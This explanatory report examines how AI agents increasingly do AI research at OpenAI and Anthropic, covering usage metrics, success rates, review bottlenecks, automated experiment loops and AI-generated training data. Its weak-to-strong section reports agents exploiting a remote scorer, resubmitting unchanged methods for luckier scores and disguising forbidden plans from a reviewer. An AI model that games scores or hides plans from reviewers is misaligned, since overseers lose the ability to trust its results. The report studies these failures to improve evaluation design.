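According to OpenAI's September report, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that agents ran for 24.8 hours per eight-hour human workday. Before June, agents' total running time was less than people's total working time, so the ratio more than tripled in less than three months.

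The ratio measures agents' running time, including that of subagents and agents that run at the same time, so it does not mean that agents did the work of 3.1 researchers for each human one. If a researcher sets five agents on the same bug for an hour and keeps the best fix, that fix adds five agent-hours. An agent may also spend an hour on an approach that fails, or finish in an hour something that would take a person all day. Running time also depends on how fast the model produces text. If OpenAI doubled that speed, agents could do the same work in fewer hours, and the ratio would fall even though they had contributed just as much.

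Use is also very uneven. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI values this use at the API prices outside customers pay, which may be well above its own costs. Since the heaviest users account for so much of the total, the typical researcher probably has fewer than 3.1 agent-workdays per day. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data leave out some use of agents.

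Across the whole company in June 2026, OpenAI found that the heaviest 1% of daily users of Codex, its coding agent, often had their agents work a combined total of more than 60 hours a day. That is equivalent to two and a half agents running around the clock. OpenAI also reports that its average engineer generates 99% of output tokens with Codex rather than ChatGPT. This figure compares two OpenAI products and leaves out everything engineers type themselves, so it doesn't mean that AI writes 99% of the code.

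OpenAI's breakdown of tokens by phase gives some idea of what the agents do. Between January and August, token use grew in every category of research work, including code, technical help and monitoring, though high-level planning remained minimal. The growth in technical help is consistent with a drop in the number of requests researchers post in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for support. OpenAI knows of no other channel run by people where requests have risen to make up for the drop.

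Token counts understate monitoring for the same reason they understate planning. An agent watching a training run overnight may write only one line every few minutes, yet it might save a run that uses thousands of chips.

OpenAI also counted experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August 2026 in data going back to January 2025. The number rose along with use of Codex, but OpenAI's supply of compute also grew a good deal over the same period, and researchers with more chips would probably have run more experiments anyway.

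### Success rates and human help

An agent can run for hours and write thousands of lines of code without doing what anyone wanted, so Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at its staff's tasks. It sorts the tasks into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended, where open-ended means the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks, such as the case of the crashing training jobs, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

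A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked and needed no corrections. Another instance of Claude judges this, and it may make the same errors. A lack of corrections may also mean either that the work was right or that the engineer had no time to check it, and the second explanation becomes more likely as each person supervises more agents.

The rate also depends on what people choose to delegate. If staff stop giving Claude the kinds of problems it handles badly, the rate will rise even if the model doesn't improve. Anthropic notes that changes in workload can move the figures in the short term. Such effects seem unlikely to explain a 50-point rise, especially since benchmark scores rose over the same months, but the trend is more trustworthy than the exact figure of 76%.

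OpenAI also used an AI classifier to grade its agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and looked for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026 at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which makes the remaining grades more reliable but probably excludes many of the vague tasks that are hardest for agents.

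OpenAI also defines success more loosely than Anthropic does, since a task can count even if a person had to step in. People did so in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents attempted 100 tasks of that length and finished 70, 40 of them with help, the success rate would be 70% by OpenAI's definition and 30% by Anthropic's. Readers therefore can't tell whose agents are better by comparing the companies' published rates.

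The intervention figure is still useful because it shows how much the agents depended on people even when they did well. How much help each intervention involved is less clear, because telling an agent which file to open counts as an intervention, and so would spending an hour correcting a mistaken plan.

### The work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes an index of AI involvement that covers the company's model development more broadly. The paper also presents measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its compute. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of automation and gives each level a plain name, such as "AI leads" for level 4. Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

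| Claude's involvement | Meaning | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Claude does the whole task and needs no person | None |
| AI leads | Claude does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises | About 26% |
| AI collaborates | Claude and a person share the task | More than about 64% |
| AI assists, or no AI | A person does most or all of the task | Less than 10% |

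The last two shares follow from IT之家's report that more than 90% of the work was at "AI collaborates" or above.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It arranged the tasks in a tree of 542 categories and subcategories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude judge assigned the levels.

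The index covers far more of the job than a count of merged lines of code, because people also leave records when they plan experiments, interpret results or coordinate with other teams. It still misses work that leaves no record. If two researchers decide over lunch to abandon a project, they may save a month of compute without writing anything down. People probably make many of their most important decisions this way, so the index may overstate Claude's share of the total work.

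The share also depends on how much weight each task carries. Suppose a company's work falls into four categories and AI leads one of them. If every category counts equally, the share is 25%, even if that category takes up only 5% of the staff's time. The index records whether a task has crossed into a new level, so a small improvement in a model can produce a large jump. Many tasks may have been just below "AI leads" in February and reached it together, so the rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26 times.

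*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic watches the move from "collaborates" to "leads" because AI could come to make more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The 26% does not measure how many such decisions Claude already makes, because a person can set the goal of a task that Claude leads and can refuse the result. The index also does not record whether Claude could alter the test that judges its work.

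Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish these measures regularly. A series would be more useful than a single figure, as long as the method stays fixed. If a newer Claude replaces the judge and grades more generously, the index will rise even if nobody works differently. Anthropic could guard against this by having the old and new judges grade the same tasks and publishing both results.

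### When people can't review fast enough

As agents write more of the code, engineers spend more of their time checking it. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code after that point and only review it. One employee had already gone about five months without writing any.

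Review becomes harder to keep up with as agents write more code. If each change takes eight hours to write and two hours to review, an engineer with a 40-hour week can write four changes and review four of a colleague's. Suppose agents take over the writing and the number of changes per engineer rises eightfold to 32. Reviewing them at the old pace would take 64 hours a week. Even engineers who did nothing but review could spend only 75 minutes on each change, instead of 120. If they took longer, unreviewed changes would pile up, and faster agents would only add to the queue.

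This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic cites the law to explain why human review became a bottleneck as its output grew. The company also has more new ideas, tools and projects than it can pursue. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and limit progress.

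The strain extends well beyond AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week.

Automated review does some of engineers' reviewing for them, but it can also raise false alarms that they have to investigate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes contain a serious bug. A reviewer that catches a third of them, roughly Anthropic's estimate for its Claude reviewer on past incidents, finds about three. If it also flags 5% of the sound changes, it adds about 50 false alarms, and more than nine in ten of its warnings are wrong. Engineers who see mostly false alarms tend to stop reading warnings. People may also look less carefully at the changes containing the seven missed bugs, because the automated reviewer has already passed them.

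Outside the codebase, too, people see only a tiny part of what agents do. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of finished work each week, and a person reviews roughly the 50 with the highest priority, or one in 2,000. A few people can read 50 transcripts carefully, but how much that helps depends almost entirely on how well the software ranks the flagged transcripts.

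Companies can make better use of scarce reviewers by sorting changes by how much harm a mistake could do. A change to a script that draws graphs might need only automated checks, leaving engineers more time to review training code and scoring tests. This works only if the agent that wrote a change doesn't also decide how risky it is.

Reviewers need knowledge as well as time, and some of that knowledge used to come from helping colleagues. An Anthropic employee described work as a "gift economy of small favors", such as getting a colleague's script to run. Claude now does these favours faster, but the employee considered each one "a lost bid for human collaboration". Engineers who fix many colleagues' scripts learn how the parts of a system fit together and where they tend to break. If agents do all this work, companies will have to find another way to train the people who approve the agents'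 changes.

### What the companies don't publish

All of these figures come from the AI companies themselves. Toner and colleagues found that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies, and that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast progress. Each company also chooses what to count. Anthropic's main figures are shares of code and tasks, while OpenAI's are running time, spending and tokens, and one kind cannot be converted into the other.

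Wheatley reports that Anthropic published its methods partly so that other companies could make the same measurements. A common method would help, but each company would probably use its own model as the judge, and a stricter judge could make a company's agents look less independent. Outsiders could test for this by giving every judge the same tasks. Compute is easier to verify than most of what goes into AI research, but it does not measure how much of the work agents do. Anthropic also warns that the share of compute it spends on safety does not show its total effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model.

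Outside evaluators with access to internal records could fill some of the gaps. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and have them monitor measures like these. Much of the evidence may still stay private. METR had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) and could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

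The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of where agents save the most time would be useful to a competitor. It also means that companies have the most reason to withhold the best evidence on the subject. METR could at least disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Full publication would still have left some questions open, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

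How much of the work agents do is much harder to estimate for other developers. Google's 75% covers code, and the internal data that Naam compared with benchmarks concern the length of task that agents can manage, so neither shows how much of Gemini's development AI leads. Musk's remark that people are less and less in the loop at xAI includes no figure. ByteDance staff helped to write the five-level scheme by Duan and colleagues, but its count of 491 papers describes published research, and a company's daily practice can be well ahead of its papers or well behind them. Estimates are no easier to make for the other Chinese developers or for Meta. The lack of comparable figures is not evidence that their agents do less, because any company can buy coding agents and could hand most of its engineering to them without announcing it.

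## AI that runs experiments and proposes research ideas

The amount of code agents write and the hours they run don't show whether they discover anything. Agents have had their clearest research successes on problems where a program can score every attempt. They do much worse when someone has to decide what a good result would look like.

### The propose-and-score loop

Most automated experiments follow the same short loop. It starts with a working program, such as the training code for a small model, and a way to score it.

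1. Propose a change to the best program so far.
2. Run the changed program, usually for a fixed time.
3. Score the result.
4. Keep the change if the score improved. Otherwise go back to the old program.
5. Repeat until the time or money runs out.

Step 4 replaces the best program so far, *x*, with the changed version, *x′*, only if the new score *s*(*x′*) is higher than *s*(*x*), so the recorded score never gets worse. Nobody has to understand why a change helped, and a bad proposal wastes only the time it takes to run.

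Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, showed that this loop could improve the training of a leading model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe it as an evolutionary search in which language models propose the changes. It keeps a collection of promising programs and builds on several of them. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which suggests that the operation took up roughly 5% of that time. On a $50 million training run, a 1% saving would be worth $500,000. AlphaEvolve itself ran on Gemini models, so they helped reduce the cost of training later Gemini models.

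In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days on the training code of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of about 3%. According to *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent may edit only the file of training code, not the data preparation or the scoring. The system saves every experiment, so the agent can read what it has already tried before proposing something new. Karpathy had already tuned this code well, but the agent found that one step in the model's attention mechanism lacked a scaling factor.

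Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, and its training time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A change that had passed by luck should not help a different model, so a good part of the improvement was real, though some of the 20 changes may not have helped.

Some critics told Karpathy that Google and Microsoft had used such loops for years under the name AutoML. They were right about the loop, but AutoML mostly relied on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to propose changes, while an agent can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write whatever code is needed to test it. Kahn also points out that the agent adjusted a much smaller model, not the one it ran on, so it was not improving itself.

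By June 2026 automated systems were beating records that people had worked on in public. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports results on three benchmarks. The first is to train the best possible small language model with a small compute budget. The score is bits per byte, the average amount of information needed to correct the model's predictions for each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Recursive's system reduced the record from 0.9372 to 0.9109. That is only 2.8% lower, but the system could match the old record 1.3 times as fast. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a set standard as quickly as possible, the system cut the time from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. The third benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, is to speed up GPU kernels, the short programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. The task resembles AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini.

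*Recursive AI's First Results* credits the company with the best result on all three and describes another run on the language-model task that started from a plain, untuned design. The system lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the previous record. However, many of the best tricks for these contests are discussed online, so the system may have recalled some of its improvements rather than discovered them.

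Other developers' models also do well at this kind of work. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 unsupervised runs, some lasting eight days, by 18 leading models on a version of the NanoGPT contest. Kirgis and colleagues list it among the projects in which agents beat the human baseline.

### How much a speed-up is worth

Anthropic repeats one such test for every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

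Anthropic warns against treating the 52 figure as a speed-up for real training, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a better guide to how much improvement is left in code that expert engineers have already tuned. The test is more useful for comparing models, since they all start from the same code. It doesn't show how far a person would get in a week, so it is less informative about people.

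Recursive says its benchmarks suit automation because they have clear metrics, their results vary little from run to run, and developers can protect the scoring against cheating. Speed also matters. Autoresearch runs about 12 experiments an hour, so an agent can have several improvements by morning even if 97% of its experiments fail. Karpathy argues that a swarm of agents could work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate". Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, ran autoresearch overnight on a company model and reported a 19% gain from 37 experiments.

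A company developing a leading model often lacks such a metric, because it can't afford 700 full-size training runs. Karpathy expects companies to let agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas at larger and larger sizes. However, this method would miss changes that help only large models. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a conference talk about Recursive's plans, Socher (2026) likewise distinguishes short optimisation runs from research systems that really improve themselves.

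### An open problem with a score

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project gave agents an unsolved problem but still scored their work numerically. The problem is how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study it by using a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from the labels without copying the errors.

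Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, score each method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

PGR = (*P* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

*W* is the weak teacher's performance, *C* is the strong student's performance when trained on correct labels, and *P* is its performance with the method being tested. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75.

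The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared their findings in a forum. Their work cost about $18,000.

The agents used 800 hours in total, about seven times the 112 hours that two people would use working eight-hour days for seven days. The agents could also invent methods, while the people were tuning methods from earlier papers. With more time, the people might have closed much more of the gap. But the agents cost $22 an hour, cheap enough for a company to buy the extra hours.

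Wen and colleagues found that human guidance helped agents when it was broad but made results worse when it was detailed. Agents that were each given a different broad direction improved faster and scored higher than agents given none, which soon converged on a few ideas. When the researchers imposed a fixed sequence of steps, agents rushed into full experiments instead of first running a small test of the assumption behind an idea.

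Not all of the discoveries carried over to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and saw a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. That method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, not 0.97, and the researchers suspect that they adapted it poorly. They also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit particular features of the models and data they were developed on, which a production model may not share.

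Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested transfer more thoroughly in a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. For all ten, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though these were still far smaller than the models companies sell.

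Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave each up to eight hours. On all seven behaviours that people chose to work on, the agents' best method overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average. But the people never saw scores for their ideas and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Because these conditions favour the agents so strongly, Anthropic treats the comparison mainly as support for a division of labour in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

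In a fairer comparison from the same project, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own starting point in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. When a problem has a good measure of success, an expert's first idea may help little once an agent can test a hundred others.

### When the score is wrong

A change's score is its quality plus some measurement error. The loop keeps the change with the highest score, so it selects for large positive errors as well as high quality. This hardly matters with five attempts, but with thousands, the winner may be a program that exploits a flaw in the measurement.

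Wen and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing the correct labels from the agents' machines and having a remote service score the predictions. But the agents worked out labels from the scores. An agent would submit one answer for an uncertain example, then the other, leaving everything else the same. The submission that scored higher had the correct label. Agents also trained many copies of a model with different random settings, kept the luckiest copy and used it to train the next batch.

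Other shortcuts produced correct answers but defeated the purpose. On the mathematics data, agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right. On the coding data, they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Neither trick uses the weak teacher, so neither helps explain how to supervise a stronger model. The researchers had predicted none of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only at very low limits, such as ten over hundreds of hours of work.

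In the follow-up, another Claude model read the code for every method before it ran, and the agents never saw the benchmark's test examples. A later check by Claude Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer or built training data that imitated the benchmark. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its task. The 2.4% is best read as a minimum, because the check relied partly on agents stating their intentions in their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues don't think these agents were trying hard to hide.

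Autoresearch tuned existing code and the weak-to-strong project worked on an unsolved problem, but control over the two projects was similar under the six tests for separating assisted research from autonomous self-modification.

| Test | Autoresearch | Weak-to-strong project |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A small model's training code | Training methods for a small model |
| Who set the goal | Karpathy | Anthropic's researchers |
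| Who proposed it | The agent | Agents, within broad directions from people |
| Who judges it | Software, using a locked file | Software, using a remote score that agents learned to exploit |
| Who approves it | Nobody during the run, Karpathy before the larger model | Nobody during the run, researchers before the trial on Sonnet 4 |
| Carries over? | No, the agent's own model stays the same | No clear gain on Sonnet 4 |

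In both cases, the agents worked very independently, but not on themselves. One experiment by Chen and colleagues came closer to this. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. People had chosen what to measure, and Sonnet 5 could change only the data.

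### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers whose experiments take days can't run every one they think of, so they have to judge which to run next. Anthropic tested how well Claude makes this judgement, using records of its own staff's work from January to March 2026. It looked for moments when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a wrong turn. It gave different Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better.

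Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice at 51% of 129 such moments. Mythos Preview did so at 64% in April 2026. With a sample this size, each figure could easily be off by eight percentage points, so the improvement is likely but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic had picked these moments because the person had chosen badly, and it ran the same test on 127 moments when the person had chosen well. There, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If one in five of a researcher's decisions were bad, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would have the better suggestion about 29% of the time overall. It would be useful to consult but a poor replacement for the researcher, unless it could also identify which decisions need a second opinion. The judge was told where the researcher's choice led but had to guess where the model's would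 have led, which may have influenced both results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids that problem by running the experiments. The benchmark has eight research tasks, such as choosing pretraining data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code. This prevents programming skill from being mistaken for good thinking about experiments. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip.

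For comparison, 24 experts did the tasks with the same coding agent and the same budget. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant field first, did not let them use AI to plan or interpret experiments, and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. They compared how much computing the experts and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model needed 20, the ratio is 2. This ratio measures a researcher's skill, which is different from the quality of a training method, though improving either saves compute.

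Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Models are reaching the expert's result much sooner, but the quality of their final results still doubles about every 14.6 months, so they are not going beyond the expert's result at the same pace.

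Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify the originality of 540 of the AI systems' final submissions. Most followed a known recipe or combined published parts, some changed a part substantially, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, which weakens this as evidence of a human advantage. A 40-hour task on one chip may offer little reason to invent anything.

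The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at deciding which results to believe. The strongest experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same run, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could spend hours building on a difference that was only noise.

TasteVal's tasks all come with a fast and reliable score, which researchers often lack. To see how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks and retested two models. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, the drops are not statistically significant. No expert attempted the version with hidden scoring, so it is unknown whether people's scores would have fallen as much.

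### Research without a score

Some developers have tested AI-written research by submitting it to conferences. A 2025 workshop reviewed three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has twice had two committees judge the same papers independently. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if NeurIPS had repeated the process. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successful ones.

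Kirgis and colleagues instead used graders who already knew the problem. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables expects. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own use of the model, and additional GPU credits. The original researchers then graded the resulting paper as they would a conference submission.

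They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject). Engineering was not the problem, since the agents repaired broken GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. Their first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the researchers had started with.

The agents dropped those ideas too easily, after weak results on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. Instead of trying another, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

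AI reviewers had told the agents about many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the paper was honest but dull, then stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the team repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had almost nothing left for the writing. It also produced no original contribution.

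Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These are reasons to be careful about the exact grades, but a mild bias is unlikely to have lowered a good paper's grade to 1.

The more serious limitation is the age of the models. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 and Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, so repeating the study today would probably produce better experiments. It is harder to say whether a newer agent would abandon a failing project and start again. TasteVal doesn't test this, because its models always have a score that shows when an approach isn't working.

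### What remains of the human lead

Anthropic sees research taste as people's remaining advantage, which includes knowing which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Wen and colleagues question how much this advantage matters. They suggest that if taste means picking directions that turn out well, trying a variety of directions may replace it, since nine agents can follow nine directions without anyone knowing beforehand which is best.

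Trying many varied ideas is more likely to replace research taste when each experiment takes little compute. If an experiment takes 30 minutes on one GPU, 150 attempts take only 75 GPU-hours. If each attempt took three weeks on 10,000 GPUs, a company might manage one or two, and a researcher who could tell in advance which ideas were more promising would be extremely valuable. Human judgement is therefore likely to matter longest in decisions about the largest training runs.

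People also still choose how the agents' work is scored. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in safety research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without exploiting them. This is hard because the designer has to anticipate what hundreds of agents will try. The weak-to-strong researchers didn't foresee any of the exploits, even though they knew their problem well.

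Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. The next-step test and TasteVal both support this for decisions within a project. For larger decisions, it is unclear what developers would train a model on. One option is expert opinion. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses 92 pairs of safety research proposals to test whether a model prefers the same ones as experienced researchers. But Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. A model trained on such preferences would also learn what researchers currently like, which is not always what turns out to be important.

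AI reviewers could also do the grading. Kirgis and colleagues note that their reviewing tools correctly rejected the agents' drafts, which suggests that models may be better at recognising weak research than at avoiding it. If so, developers could use the reviews as a training signal. But both drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The team would need to test the same tools on good papers too, to see whether they can tell the difference.

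Few projects let the agent choose the research question too. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that did so and produced five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers found the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. People still wrote the one or two sentences that set the research area, and in the development runs, changing those sentences changed the kind of research the agent produced.

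## AI that makes training data, grades and safety tests for later models

An AI system can shape its successor without proposing any research. Companies train new models on text that older models wrote, reward them with scores that other models gave, and judge them partly by tests that models ran. AISI notes that the more of this work AI does, "the more each generation shapes the next". A fault in an older model can reach a newer one through the data or the reward, or because a test misses it.

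### Text that other models wrote

Engineers give a "teacher" model a set of prompts, such as mathematics problems. The teacher writes answers, and software discards duplicates, badly formatted text and answers that fail a check. Training code then adjusts a "student" model so that it is more likely to produce the remaining text. The text is called synthetic data, and the process is called distillation. The student is often smaller than the teacher, and so cheaper to run. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a hard form of distillation, in which the student learns only from the teacher's text, from a soft form, in which it learns the probability the teacher gave to each possible next token.

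Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (a system card is a developer's account of a model's training, tests and risks) lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material. It also lists deduplication and classification as ways of cleaning the data. The quoted description doesn't specify which models generated the synthetic data or how much of it Anthropic used.

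A model can learn from its own text. Yanagisawa and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, write worked solutions to school mathematics problems, discarded those with wrong final answers, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of such problems, rose from 30.0% to 61.2%. Part of the gain probably came from discarding the wrong solutions, which added knowledge of the right answers that the model didn't have, and part may have come from practice at setting out a solution.

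People choose the prompts and design the filters, but they can read only a small sample of the data the model generates. Filters catch only the problems their designers anticipated. For example, a check on final answers passes a solution that reaches the right number by a wrong method, and the later model then learns that method.

### AI feedback as the reward

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. For qualities that software can't check, such as politeness or honesty, companies at first paid people to compare pairs of answers, which was slow and expensive. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which gave much of this work to a model.

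The method had two stages. In the first, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a principle from a written list (the "constitution") and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and an AI grader picked the one that fitted a principle better. Anthropic used those choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and used the scores for reinforcement learning. People still compared answers for helpfulness. For harmlessness, they wrote the principles and tested the finished model but did not label individual answers.

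The Georgetown workshop found that AI grading is widely used. It has the same weakness as other scores, because training rewards a model for any output the grader rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake.

Suppose a grader compares pairs of answers, one written confidently and one cautiously, and style is unrelated to quality. A fair grader would pick the confident answer half the time. This grader makes a mistake in 5% of such pairs, always in favour of the confident answer, so it picks that answer 55% of the time. When both answers have the same style, it makes no mistakes.

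In each round, the model writes many pairs of answers, the grader picks the winners, and the company trains the model until its mix of styles matches theirs. If a share *p* of the answers is confident, the share in the next round is

p′ = p² + 0.55 · 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.1 · p(1 − p)

The p² counts pairs in which both answers are confident, and the next term counts mixed pairs that the confident answer wins.

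| Rounds of training | Confident answers | Pairs the grader gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 73% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 89% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 96% | 0.4% |

The grader's bias stays constant, but the model changes a lot because the same small advantage applies in every round. The grader appears to improve because it errs only on mixed pairs, which become rare. Its accuracy on the model's current answers rises from 97.5% to 99.6% while the cautious style nearly disappears.

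A single run of reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point. Under the usual formula for turning comparisons into rewards, a 55–45 preference for confident answers gives them a reward advantage of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If β is the strength of the penalty and the model began with an even mix, it scores best by writing e^(0.20/β) confident answers for every cautious one. The strength of the penalty therefore matters at least as much as the size of the bias: 55% of answers are confident when β is 1, 88% when it is 0.1 and 98% when it is 0.05.

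Developers can look for such a bias by giving the grader pairs of answers that differ only in style, but a small check may miss it. With 100 pairs, even a fair grader would pick the confident answer at least 55 times in about 18% of checks. A thousand pairs would usually be enough. Developers also have to suspect confidence in order to test for it, and a grader can favour length, flattery, familiar phrasing or something nobody has named. The September survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* lists the quality of feedback and independent validation among the central constraints on self-improving systems.

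### AI-run safety tests and monitors

Anthropic tests new models with automated audits. People write scenarios and scoring criteria, then an auditor model plays the user over many turns and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviour such as deception. People can check any individual transcript but can't read them all.

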